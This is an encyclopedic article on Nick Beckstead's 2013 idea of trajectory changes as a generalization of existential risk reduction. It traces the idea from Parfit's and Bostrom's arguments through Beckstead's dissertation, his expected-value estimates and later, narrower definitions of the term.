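# Trajectory changes: Nick Beckstead's 2013 generalization of existential risk reduction

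## The case for preventing extinction before Beckstead

A trajectory change is a lasting shift in the course of civilization's development. The philosopher Nick Beckstead gave the term this sense in 2013, in a doctoral dissertation and an online post, to amend an argument that had persuaded a number of philosophers and donors concerned with the very long run. According to that argument, humanity's possible future is so large that preventing human extinction, and a few other equally final disasters, matters more than anything else an altruist could do. Beckstead agreed that the long-run future matters most, but he doubted that preventing extinction must therefore come first, because it is only one way to make the whole future better. The older argument comes mainly from Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom.

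### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before it, and Parfit was interested in which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

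Parfit thought that killing the last 1 percent of humanity would be a greater loss than killing the first 99 percent, because it would end a history that survivors could continue. The difference in deaths runs the other way. With the world population of the time, about 4.8 billion, a war that killed 99 percent would kill roughly 4.75 billion people, and killing the rest would add fewer than 50 million. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If the whole of that possible history were a day, Parfit wrote, the part behind us would fill a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds if civilization is 5,000 years old).

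Parfit expected two groups with different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, would regret the loss of future achievements, since the highest ones probably lie in future centuries. The comparison therefore does not depend on utilitarianism, although much of the later literature is utilitarian in spirit.

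Parfit assumes that the surviving one percent would rebuild. If they instead lived in scattered villages for a million years and then died out, much of the difference in value between his two wars would disappear. He also only ranks outcomes, and does not say in this passage how likely either war is or how much anyone should give up to make it less likely. Turning the ranking into a priority requires a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

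### Expected value and the cost of delay

The usual rule is to maximize expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the highest total. Suppose a donor can fund a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives, or a vaccine project that has a one in a hundred chance of saving 5,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives and the vaccine project's is 50, so the rule favours the vaccine project, even though it will very probably achieve nothing. If the possible benefit is large enough, a tiny change in its probability can outweigh a certain benefit. The case for preventing extinction relies heavily on this rule, though whether anyone should follow it that far is a serious question, to which Beckstead gave two chapters of his dissertation.

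In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many future lives are at stake, starting with what we lose by delaying technological development. With very advanced technology, an enormous population could live happily on the energy of the stars. Until someone develops that technology, the energy escapes into space, and every year of delay forgoes the lives that the year's energy could have supported.

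The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom's more cautious estimate assumes that an average star can sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, so the supercluster can hold 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10²³ fewer lives, or some 30 trillion fewer for every second of delay, which Bostrom rounds up to 10¹⁴. A bolder estimate replaces biological humans with minds that run on computers. The output of one star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so a star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. A century's delay would then mean 10³⁸ fewer lives.

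Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being across all lives, whenever people live them, should put safety ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to favor haste. The stars will last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. A catastrophe that stops humanity from ever using the stars would lose all of their potential value.

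The trade-off fits on one line. Suppose a mature civilization would produce value at a steady rate *v* per year for *T* years. A delay of *d* years costs *dv*. Cutting the probability of permanent failure by *p* gains *pTv* in expectation. The two are equal when

*d* = *pT*.

If the future lasts a billion years and the risk is cut by one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years. Bostrom says that a reduction of a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

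The rate *v* drops out, so only the length of the future matters when comparing speed with safety, not the huge population figures. Those figures matter when someone weighs the future against the needs of people alive today. This simple calculation also assigns the same *v* to every civilization that survives, whatever it is like, which is roughly what Beckstead later objected to.

Bostrom thought that part of the conclusion holds even for utilitarians with a "person-affecting" view, who give no weight to the lives of people who might never exist. They have more reason to want faster technological progress, because people now alive might live to enjoy the results, but a disaster that killed everyone first would prevent that. For total utilitarians, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, a much later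 paper, quotes that line as the natural case for working only on such risks.

### Existential risk and maxipok

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In the wording Beckstead quotes, such a risk could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of a good future. An existential catastrophe is the event being risked. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes descendants who are no longer human, or who never were.

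The second half of the definition extends the concept beyond extinction. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts existential catastrophes into four classes using the concept of technological maturity, a stage at which humanity's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible.

- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
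- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never gets there, perhaps because it collapses and does not recover. The survivors of Parfit's 99% war would belong here if they stayed in their villages for good.
- *Flawed realization*: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably bad. A permanent worldwide tyranny equipped with superb technology would be an example.
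- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them for ever.

Most of the later difficulties come from flawed realization, which covers futures in which humanity survives and civilization is rich and capable, but most of the value is missing. How much value must be missing before a future counts as "drastically" worse is a matter of judgement.

Bostrom drew a practical rule, maxipok, from this concept: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind and did not claim it overrides every other moral consideration. He again supported it with expected value. His 2013 paper assumes a deliberately modest future in which the Earth alone supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives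 of a century each. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

Maxipok is simple because it sorts all futures into two groups, OK and not OK. It treats a future that is barely OK the same as a magnificent one. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom defended this coarseness for a world in which likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad.

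The rule would have little practical importance if the risks were negligible. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) reports that some people who have studied the question carefully estimate a greater than 10% chance that a catastrophe will destroy human civilization within the next century. He adds that such estimates involve subjective judgement and come from a self-selected group.

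### Beckstead's two texts of 2013

Beckstead, born in 1985, came to these questions through global poverty. He took a degree in mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, then went to Rutgers for his doctorate. As a graduate student he helped to found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to highly effective charities, and he pledged half of his after-tax income until retirement. Muehlhauser introduces him in a July 2013 interview, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, as a former director of research for Giving What We Can, a former summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell and a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had just become a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford. He later made grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy and ran the FTX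 Future Fund, from which he resigned when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Beckstead submitted the dissertation, supervised by the moral philosopher Larry Temkin, in May 2013. Its thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years. The claim is only about good and bad consequences, and leaves open what duties anyone has. Beckstead did not claim to be very confident in it, but he thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence. In the acknowledgements he thanks Bostrom for extensive comments on early chapters and Parfit for considerations he would otherwise have missed, so the dispute was friendly.

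Before he wrote about trajectories, Beckstead planned a thesis on existential risk. The second chapter of his undated plan, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, is titled "The Case for Focusing on Existential Risk". The plan won £2,000 in a Future of Humanity Institute competition on "crucial considerations" for humanity's future, but the institute's announcement is also undated. *FHI Essay Competition*, a notice of the contest, required entrants to be philosophy students and to submit a two-page thesis proposal. *Competition Results* shows that the institute's 2013 contest had a different theme, collective wisdom. The original theme returned in 2014, but Beckstead had already finished his thesis by then, and the institute did not award that year's top prize. He therefore almost certainly won before 2013, which would date the plan to 2012 at the latest.

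In the plan, Beckstead proposed to argue that it is important that people exist in the future, that further periods of flourishing do not add less value than earlier ones, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximize expected value even in one-shot gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. From these claims he inferred that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of even the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries.

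Much of this went into the finished thesis. The opening chapter, on why moral intuitions are unreliable, kept its title, "How Could We Be So Wrong?", and the chapter on whether "extra" people count for less also kept its title. The treatment of long shots changed. In the plan, Beckstead wanted to put an upper bound on how good an outcome can be, so that tiny chances of infinite value could not dictate every decision, but by 2013 he regarded the problem as a paradox without a known solution.

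The larger change was in the central chapter. It was called "The Case for Focusing on Existential Risk" in the plan and "The Case for Shaping the Far Future" in the thesis, where one of its subsections explains why the upshot is to "focus on trajectory changes" rather than to "minimize existential risk". Beckstead still called existential risk reduction potentially the most attractive way of shaping the far future, and he used it as the main example through much of the thesis, partly because it is easier to understand than the alternatives.

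Beckstead told Muehlhauser that the thesis had less than he wanted on how altruists should change what they do, partly because he feared the complaint that such material "isn't philosophy". His post of 27 May 2013 addresses that question directly. He wrote it for effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and argument, and then to give money or choose careers accordingly. Quite a few of them cited Bostrom's argument as their main reason for putting existential risk first. Many of these also believed that the best way to reduce the risk is to plan against specific catastrophes, and that the best donations go to charities devoted mainly to that work. As an example, Beckstead cited a comment by Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group working on risks from advanced AI. Muehlhauser had written that many people,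 if they thought it through, would conclude that reducing existential risk is the most valuable thing they can do.

Beckstead granted in the post that targeted work of this kind is a promising cause, and that some of its prominent defenders had other arguments for it. He disagreed with readers who thought Bostrom's argument had settled the matter. Bostrom agreed that it had not settled which methods to use. In an e-mail printed below the post, he told Beckstead that whether direct or indirect work lowers existential risk more is a separate question from maxipok.

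## What a trajectory change is

Beckstead uses the world's development trajectory to mean a rough summary of how the future will unfold. It covers facts that matter on a large scale: how rich people are, which technologies they have, how happy they are, how far science and culture have developed, and how well things are going overall at each time. He suggests picturing a graph of each of these quantities over time. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in these graphs.

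Wealth and technology matter mostly for their effects, while the graph of how well things are going overall already takes everything else into account. Two futures could have identical graphs for wealth and technology but differ in how well things go overall, for example if only one of them has slavery. The value of a trajectory change depends on how it changes this overall graph.

Speaking of "the" trajectory also suggests that only one future is possible. Beckstead concedes in a footnote that there may be many possible trajectories, and that "probability distribution over possible trajectories" would be more accurate, but he thought the phrase too cumbersome to repeat. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century and will otherwise flourish, and somebody lowers that chance to 9%. This changes the probabilities of the two possible trajectories but not the trajectories themselves,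 and at least one later dispute about the term is over whether that counts as a trajectory change.

### One cured child, three kinds of benefit

Beckstead's standard example of an ordinary good deed is curing a child's blindness. He divides the benefits of good deeds into three kinds, and a single cure can produce all three.

Proximate benefits are the fairly short-run, fairly predictable benefits that a donor has in mind. If a donation cures a child's blindness, the child will see and will probably have a better life. A careful donor might add that the child's parents will have more free time and that his school will spend less on teaching him.

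The child then grows up to be a more productive worker, which benefits other people, who affect others in turn. Beckstead calls these ripple effects. Many economies have grown exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, and he finds it plausible that if they had started out larger, the extra resources would have compounded at a similar rate. At 2% a year, an extra $1,000 becomes about $52,000 after 200 years, so later generations may gain far more than the child does. On an exponential curve, being slightly larger also means being slightly ahead. An economy that grows by 2% a year and is 0.02% bigger than it would have been is about four days ahead of schedule. This second kind of benefit is speeding up development, where the world moves along the same curves but reaches each point a little sooner. Some good deeds do little to speed up development. Beckstead's examples are hospice care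 and anesthetics for animals, which arguably have much weaker ripple effects than improving people's computers.

The cure has an effect of the third kind only if it changes where the curves lead. Suppose the child grows up to found a lasting moral movement that wins over his country. The graphs then change shape permanently. Almost no child will do anything like this, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so this part of the benefit is a tiny chance of a very large effect. Even that effect may be small relative to the future as a whole. Beckstead has in mind lasting changes in values and social norms that make the whole future a hundredth, a thousandth or even a millionth better or worse.

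Beckstead is classifying benefits, so it makes little sense to ask whether curing blindness "is" a trajectory change. A donor can only ask how much of its expected benefit falls into each category.

### Could it have gone otherwise, and can we still undo it?

Two ideas from history and the social sciences work well as tests of whether something is a trajectory change rather than a speed-up or a passing effect, though Beckstead says only that his concept is related to them.

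An event is historically contingent if it could easily have turned out differently. Beckstead points out that without Thomas Edison, somebody else would eventually have come up with the light bulb. The existence of light bulbs is therefore not contingent, and the obvious benefits of Edison's work are proximate benefits and a speed-up. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of computers, candles, wheelbarrows and the printing press. He offers the rise of Christianity, the creation of the US Constitution and the influence of Marxism as candidates for contingent events.

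An arrangement is path dependent if the world could easily have had a different one, but past events make it hard or impossible to switch now. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Its layout happened to suit typewriter makers, many people learned it, and a shared layout has advantages. Economists dispute whether QWERTY is worse than its rivals. Beckstead also quotes the political scientist Paul Pierson, who argued in 2000 that politics is full of such cases, and that small or chance events can start a course of action that is almost impossible to reverse.

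Which song topped the charts in some week of 1962 could easily have been different, but it matters little now, so it passes only one of the two tests. The US Constitution passes both, because the men who deliberated over it could have produced a different document, and it is now difficult to amend. Beckstead thinks Christianity passes both too. Aspects of its morality still influence the world, and it was not inevitable that a dominant religion would teach them in exactly those ways, so he counts Jesus's death and Paul's writing of his epistles as trajectory changes.

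A change can pass both tests without being important. Beckstead's example of a very small trajectory change is the destruction of a species of dolphin "that we really loved". The loss is avoidable and, as far as anyone knows, permanent, but it barely changes the graph of how well things are going overall.

The contingency test is less firm than it looks, because almost anything is contingent if we describe it exactly enough. The precise text of the Constitution surely was, but it is much less clear whether the former colonies would have ended up with some durable federal government anyway. A trajectory summarizes facts at that coarser scale. The same applies to Christianity. Even if nobody else would have written Paul's letters, he changed the trajectory only if the world would not have arrived at a similar morality without them, and we can't rerun history to find out.

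The examples also cover very short periods compared with the millions of years or more that interest Beckstead. The Constitution dates from 1787, and Christianity is about two thousand years old. He says he means effects much more persistent than the standard examples of path dependence. These examples illustrate the mechanism but don't show how long it can last.

### Why changed values are the central case

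Beckstead holds that if we could fix a future problem now, people in the future could usually fix it too. For example, if our descendants inherit a polluted river and care about it, they can clean it up, probably with better tools than ours. This is a good reason to doubt most claims that something we do now will shape the far future.

He allows two exceptions. So much may come to depend on a standard or convention that replacing it is not worth the trouble. Values and social norms may also change, so that later generations do not see some of our problems as problems and do not try to fix them.

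The exception for values is the more powerful of the two. People can overcome high costs as they grow richer and more capable, but they still won't make a repair that nobody wants. Values also determine how people use their other powers. For example, a society that does not care about animals may use better technology to farm more of them. For this reason, teaching the next generation slightly better moral values is one of Beckstead's main examples of a trajectory change. He notes that it might also lower existential risk, but he thinks it could improve the future even if it did not, through lasting differences in social norms, political systems and other traditions.

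Beckstead believed that reducing suffering on factory farms does very little to shape the far future, and so came to think it much less important, compared with other things, than he had before. That seems right for a reform that spares some hens but leaves attitudes unchanged. But a campaign that lastingly changed what people think they owe to animals would be the kind of trajectory change he was looking for. His conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that such campaigns do not change minds permanently, which he does not argue for.

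Changing values is a promising way to change the trajectory because later people will not want to undo the change, but this also makes a mistake hard to undo. If our descendants deny that something is a problem, they may have lost sight of something, but they may also have learned something. Anyone who had permanently locked in the values of 1750 would have preserved many that we are glad to have abandoned.

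### Four classes of future

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues describe trajectories by starting from events instead of value. They define the long-term trajectory as the path civilization takes over the entire period in which it could continue to exist, and they also draw it as curves against time. Their definition of "human civilization" covers anything that descends from the present population, including engineered species and machines. They distinguish four classes of trajectory.

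- *Status quo*: civilization stays broadly recognizable. The fourteen authors think this is unlikely to last, if only because the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years.
- *Catastrophe*: one or more events do civilization great harm. Humanity may die out at once, or survivors may lose agriculture and industry and then regain them, or not.
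- *Technological transformation*: nanotechnology, biotechnology, artificial intelligence or some combination of them puts civilization on a fundamentally different course, for better or worse.
- *Astronomical*: civilization spreads through space.

A future can belong to more than one class. For instance, a new technology might cause a catastrophe or make it possible to settle other planets.

Baum and colleagues' classification has no separate class for Beckstead's central case. A kind civilization spread across the galaxy and a cruel one both count as astronomical, and they differ only in the height of the curve, which might fall below zero for the cruel one. Baum and colleagues deliberately leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because ethical theories disagree about what belongs there. Someone who cares about total welfare will want to track population, someone who cares about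 average welfare has less reason to, and someone who cares most about the worst off will want to track inequality. Beckstead's graph doesn't specify what to measure either, but this is easier to overlook because he describes it as showing how well things are going "all-things-considered".

The typology is more useful for disasters that leave survivors. Parfit assumed that the one percent who survived his hypothetical nuclear war would rebuild. Baum and colleagues are fairly hopeful that survivors would recover agriculture, but much less hopeful about industry, which developed only once, in Britain, and perhaps only because of unusual circumstances. The cheapest fossil fuels would already be burned, although the ruins of cities would supply refined metal. In a sketch they stress is tentative, they give industry, once lost, comparable chances of returning and of never returning. If this is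 roughly right, a war with survivors could change the trajectory almost as drastically as extinction, and they conclude that extinction risks may not be in a category of their own.

### Whether a faster pace counts

Beckstead distinguishes speeding up development from trajectory changes, but making the world richer sooner also alters the graphs. Whether it alters them permanently depends on how growth ends. Baum and colleagues compare two civilizations that grow exponentially, one starting later than the other, under four assumptions.

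| How growth ends | What happens to the late starter | Lasting gap? |
|---|---|---|
| It never ends | It stays behind for ever, by the same ratio | Yes |
| It stops at a maximum size, for example when the galaxy is full | It reaches the same size later | No |
| It stops at a fixed date, for example when the expansion of the universe puts further galaxies out of reach | It stops at a smaller size and stays there | Yes |
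| Civilization collapses at a fixed date, for example when the cosmos becomes uninhabitable | It is smaller at every time until the collapse | Yes |

Beckstead's distinction between speeding up development and changing its trajectory is clearest in the second case, where growth eventually ends and a speed-up changes when civilization reaches its final state but not what that state is. If growth never ended, the distinction would disappear, because a civilization that was permanently ahead would also be permanently larger.

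Baum and colleagues think the fourth pattern, or something like it, is the most likely in the very long run, because the stars will stop shining in about 10¹⁴ years. But they expect any given region of space to fill up long before it becomes uninhabitable, so the settled core would follow the second pattern for most of its history. Speeding up by one year would then add roughly one year at full size, out of an enormous number. At the frontier, a delay could cause a permanent loss, but a small one. They point out that a civilization expanding at a constant maximum speed fills a sphere, so its size grows with the cube of time. After a billion years, a civilization that set out a year late would be smaller by about three parts in a billion. Speeding up can therefore have a lasting effect, but the direct effect is probably tiny.

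Faster progress may also affect the long-term future indirectly, by reducing the risk of extinction. Astronomers have now located the vast majority of the large asteroids near the Earth, and whatever sped up technology in the past made this happen sooner. Beckstead also offers a speculative calculation about nuclear war. Suppose that over the next hundred years there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. If the same development took 99 years instead, the chance of war might fall by a hundredth, which would lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸. Beckstead puts humanity's expected future at 10 billion years or more, so a speed-up of one year would add 100 expected years. He admits that someone else could produce a similar calculation with the opposite sign, and claims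 only that the effects are unlikely to cancel out.

The year gained is a benefit of speeding up development, and the hundred expected years are a benefit of a trajectory change. The same action produces both, which is not a problem unless someone counts the hundred years as both kinds of benefit.

### Later and narrower definitions

The term has since acquired a stricter definition. *Trajectory change*, an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, defines it as "a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future". The entry also quotes Beckstead's broader account, counts existential risk reduction as one kind of trajectory change, and lists speeding up development as an alternative aim.

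Reducing existential risk counts as a trajectory change if the definition is applied to a probability distribution over trajectories, as in Beckstead's footnote. Suppose that civilization would be worth *v*(*t*) at time *t* if it survives and nothing if it does not. With a 90% chance of survival, its expected value at *t* is 0.90*v*(*t*). Raising the chance to 91% makes that 0.91*v*(*t*), an increase of about 1.1% at every later time. William Kiely, commenting on the EA Forum entry, objected that reducing existential risk does not seem to meet the entry's definition. He is right if value means value in the future that actually happens, because lowering the risk may leave that value unchanged at every time.

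Kiely's other complaint was that the definition would not count a change as a positive trajectory change if it lowered welfare over the next few decades but left humanity better prepared for existential risks. The definition can probably accommodate this case, since a few decades hardly belong to "the long-term future". But it is still too strict, because it would exclude a reform that made a civilization worse off during its ten-thousandth century and better off ever after. Ord (2023), in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, avoids this problem by measuring the change over the whole future, as the area between the old curve and the new one.

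Other authors use the term only for improvements that do not come from preventing catastrophe. In a 2018 list of research projects, Forethought described trajectory changes as "smaller but very persistent/long-lasting improvements to total value achieved at every time" and asked whether we might do better to focus on them than on existential risk. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford drew the same contrast in an agenda that Effective Thesis quotes, and raised the possibility that some trajectory changes are worth more than existential risk mitigation. *Thoughts on "trajectory changes"*, a 2021 post by the Forum user Eevee, describes them as changes that improve the future given that no existential catastrophe occurs, and that make good futures more likely as opposed to merely okay ones. Forethought's *Better Futures* draws a similar distinction between "Surviving", the chance of avoiding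 a future of roughly zero value, and "Flourishing", how good the future is if we do avoid it.

The narrow sense is useful for comparing trajectory changes with the prevention of existential catastrophes, which is what these authors wanted to do. In Beckstead's sense, preventing such a catastrophe is itself a trajectory change, so the two can't be compared as separate aims. But the narrow sense needs a sharp boundary between them, which Bostrom's word "drastic" does not provide. A regime that permanently reduced the value of the future by 1% would count as a trajectory change, and one that reduced it by 99% would count as an existential catastrophe, even though both work through the same institutions and entrenched values.

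It is clearer to use "trajectory change" for any lasting shift in the development trajectory. Preventing an existential catastrophe is then the extreme case, and a lasting shift that neither causes nor prevents such a catastrophe is a "smaller trajectory change". The boundary between existential catastrophes and smaller trajectory changes is still vague, but a permanent loss of 50% counts as a trajectory change on either side of it. Speeding up development means reaching the same point sooner, but any permanent change it makes to where civilization is heading counts as a trajectory change.

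## From the size of the future to the priority of its trajectory

Beckstead argues for the priority of trajectory changes in the third chapter of his dissertation. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years. If so, the future has an enormous expected value. Some of our actions could change its course by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and with so much at stake, changes of that size matter more than anything else we could achieve. Beckstead counts a change as large enough even if it makes the whole future only one millionth better in expectation.

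### Ten billion expected years

Parfit had noted that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Beckstead asks how likely it is that anybody will still be living here then. Most species die out within 10 million years, but he also counts any intelligent successors whose lives matter, whatever their species. Nobody knows the objective chance that humans or these successors will last that long, so he asks what odds it would be reasonable to bet at. He thinks anyone who put the chance below 1% or above 99% would be claiming to know more about the future than people do. He uses 1%, which is lower than he really believes, to keep the estimate cautious.

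Most of the expected time comes from settling other solar systems. Some stars will burn for as long as 100 trillion years, and a civilization spread across many of them would be very hard to destroy, since it would take many separate disasters or one on a cosmic scale. Beckstead finds it plausible that space settlement is technically possible and that a billion years of progress would be enough to achieve it. So he gives our descendants, if they survive the first billion years, at least a 1% chance of going on for the full 100 trillion. The estimate is then

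0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

When Beckstead first derives this result, he misprints the last factor as 10 trillion years, which would give only 1 billion. He uses the correct figure when he repeats the calculation later in the chapter.

He means these odds as lower limits, but the rule that produces them gives different answers depending on how many steps we divide the scenario into. If we ask directly whether civilization will last 100 trillion years, and assign the minimum of 1%, the expected duration is a trillion years. If we divide the same scenario into five uncertain steps and give each 1%, the expected time among the stars is only 10,000 years. Nearly all of the 10 billion expected years also depend on leaving the solar system. A 1% chance of another billion years on Earth adds 10 million expected years, a thousandth of the total.

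### Four assumptions for adding up the future

Next, Beckstead needs a way to get from the length of the future to its value. He imagines a computer program that takes a complete history of the world, divides it into long periods such as centuries, scores how well each one went, and uses the scores to estimate the value of the whole history. He wants the program to do something like adding up the scores. He doesn't claim that this approximation works in every case, but he supports it with four assumptions.

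The most important assumption is *Period Independence*, the claim that, by and large, how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods. One century affects the next, but we count those effects in the century where they occur. One more good century improves history by the same amount whether the other centuries were wonderful or dreadful. Anyone who accepts this must reject the view that a history that improves over time is better than one with equally good centuries in the opposite order. They must also reject the view that each additional good century is worth less than the one before.

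Beckstead defends the assumption with a story he calls *Our Surprising History*. World leaders order a cost-benefit analysis of an asteroid deflection system and decide that it is well worth building, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people who now live in an unreachable region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people existed in the past, all with excellent lives. The leaders conclude that the system is much less important than they had thought, because the universe has already contained a lot of value. That seems absurd, but we would have to accept this kind of reasoning if additional lives had diminishing value.

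The story is persuasive against views that count every life anywhere in the universe, but less so against views that apply diminishing value only to the history of our own civilization, since the distant ancestors then make no difference. Beckstead examines many such variants in his fifth chapter and finds an implausible result in each. He concludes that a version of Period Independence "takes the least damage". He also points out that some concerns about the shape of history would strengthen his case. One is a special concern for humanity's highest achievements, which probably lie in the future.

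*Additionality* is the assumption that a period in which ordinary good things happen, such as people living good lives in a well-organized society, goes better than one in which nothing of value happens. Without it, an empty future might be no worse than a flourishing one. Additionality conflicts with strict person-affecting views, on which creating a happy person is never good in itself. Moderate versions of these views make less difference to the argument because they only give such lives less weight. Counting future people at a tenth of the weight of present ones, for example, reduces the future's value by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the other numbers in the argument.

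At an online lecture Beckstead gave for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in August 2013, a participant raised a different doubt about whether future periods matter. If the universe ends in a "heat death", in which nothing more can happen, why should it matter how things go before then? According to GCRI's report, *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead replied that he too will die, but his life can still go well or badly in the meantime. Good moments keep their value, and together they can make a good period of history.

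*Temporal Impartiality* means that the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs. Few philosophers dispute this, but many economists do. Beckstead borrows an example from Parfit, in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child later steps on it. If we discount harms by 5% a year simply because they are in the future, an injury 10 years from now is about 130 times worse than the same injury 110 years from now, which is very hard to believe. The assumption makes an enormous difference to the argument, because at that discount rate an endless series of years as good as this one would be worth only about 20 such years.

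Some economists reply that, without discounting, we would have to spend far too much on future generations. Beckstead answers that this is an objection to the idea that we must always do what is best. If morality lets us keep something for ourselves, we can say so without pretending that a child's injury matters less because it happens later. According to GCRI, participants at the lecture asked whether people today should make great sacrifices for the future, and Beckstead did not commit to saying they should.

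*Risk Neutrality* is the rule that the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. The argument relies heavily on it because almost any single project will probably do nothing for the long-run future.

Beckstead denies that these assumptions entail what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is a much larger possible population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The assumptions may seem to entail it, because if each barely good century adds the same amount of value, enough of them should exceed any total. But someone who accepts the assumptions can still hold that barely good lives fall below the level at which adding a life makes the world better, or that no number of barely good periods adds up to a really good one. Both positions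 have serious problems, but so does every other known way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Comparing a small cut in risk with other good deeds

If an average future century is about as good as the present one, 10 billion years of civilization are worth 100 million times as much as the last hundred years. Beckstead expects future centuries to be much better than ours, as long as our descendants keep a decent share of our values, so he considers this figure cautious too. He then uses it to compare three ways of doing good.

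For proximate benefits, he imagines a dramatic worldwide success that makes this century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That is worth one extra century. For existential risk, he takes a cut of one in a million:

10⁻⁶ × 10 billion years = 10,000 years.

This is a hundred centuries, so the tiny cut in risk is at least 100 times better than doubling the value of the present century. Speeding up development also compares badly, because we could realistically bring progress forward by a few decades at best. Both comparisons leave out ripple effects, including any effect that faster development has on existential risk.

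The hundredfold advantage depends on space settlement. If we count only Beckstead's 1% chance of another billion years on Earth, the same cut in risk yields 10 expected years, and doubling the value of this century is ten times better. If we instead think humanity has an even chance of lasting the full billion years, the cut is worth 500 years, five times as much as doubling the value of this century. So the argument can work without space settlement, but only with a higher estimate of our chance of lasting that long on Earth.

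Beckstead thinks humanity has already cut existential risk by one in a million, by tracking asteroids, reducing nuclear arsenals, watching for new diseases and building bunkers to keep governments running. He cites an estimate that the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in a given century is about one in a million. Even if every such impact caused human extinction, we would have to eliminate this risk entirely to achieve a cut of that size. But some estimates he reports put the total risk this century above 10%, and a cut of one in a million would remove less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

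All of this concerns what humanity could do collectively. An individual donor's share would be far smaller, and Beckstead says that what is best for one person may differ from what is best for the world.

### The step from existential risk to trajectory changes

Up to this point, Beckstead's argument could serve as a defense of Bostrom's conclusion. He introduces trajectory changes by asking why existential risk matters so much. Suppose the future would be worth *V* if humanity were safe. A probability *x* of a catastrophe that removes all of that value lowers the expected value to (1 − *x*)*V*, so a 1% risk lowers it by 1%. A change in values that made every future century 1% worse would lower it by the same amount, so if the first loss is overwhelmingly important, the second is too.

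Beckstead therefore replaces "minimize existential risk" with a more general rule of thumb. He concludes that producing positive trajectory changes and avoiding negative ones matters most for the far future. He reasons that proximate benefits, faster development and trajectory changes cover the most important ways of affecting the far future, and he has just argued that reducing existential risk, one kind of trajectory change, is more important than the other two categories.

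In a 2014 restatement, Beckstead sets out Bostrom's argument in six steps and changes the last three. The first three are that humanity's expected future influence is astronomically great, that the expected value of the future is therefore astronomically great, and that what matters most is therefore to maximize humanity's long-term potential.

| Step | Bostrom's argument, as Beckstead reconstructs it | Beckstead's revision |
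|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4′ | We can expect some of our actions to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount. | We can expect some of our actions to change the development trajectory by more than a ridiculously small amount. |
| 5 and 5′ | If long-term potential matters most and step 4 is true, what is best depends mainly on expected effects on existential risk. | If long-term potential matters most and step 4′ is true, what is best depends mainly on expected effects on the trajectory. |
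| 6 and 6′ | So what is best depends mainly on expected effects on existential risk. | So what is best depends mainly on expected effects on the trajectory. |

Step 5 is the weak point. Even if humanity's potential matters most and we can reduce existential risk, it does not follow that reducing that risk is the best way to increase humanity's potential, because something else might do more. Step 5′ avoids this problem by counting every lasting effect on the future.

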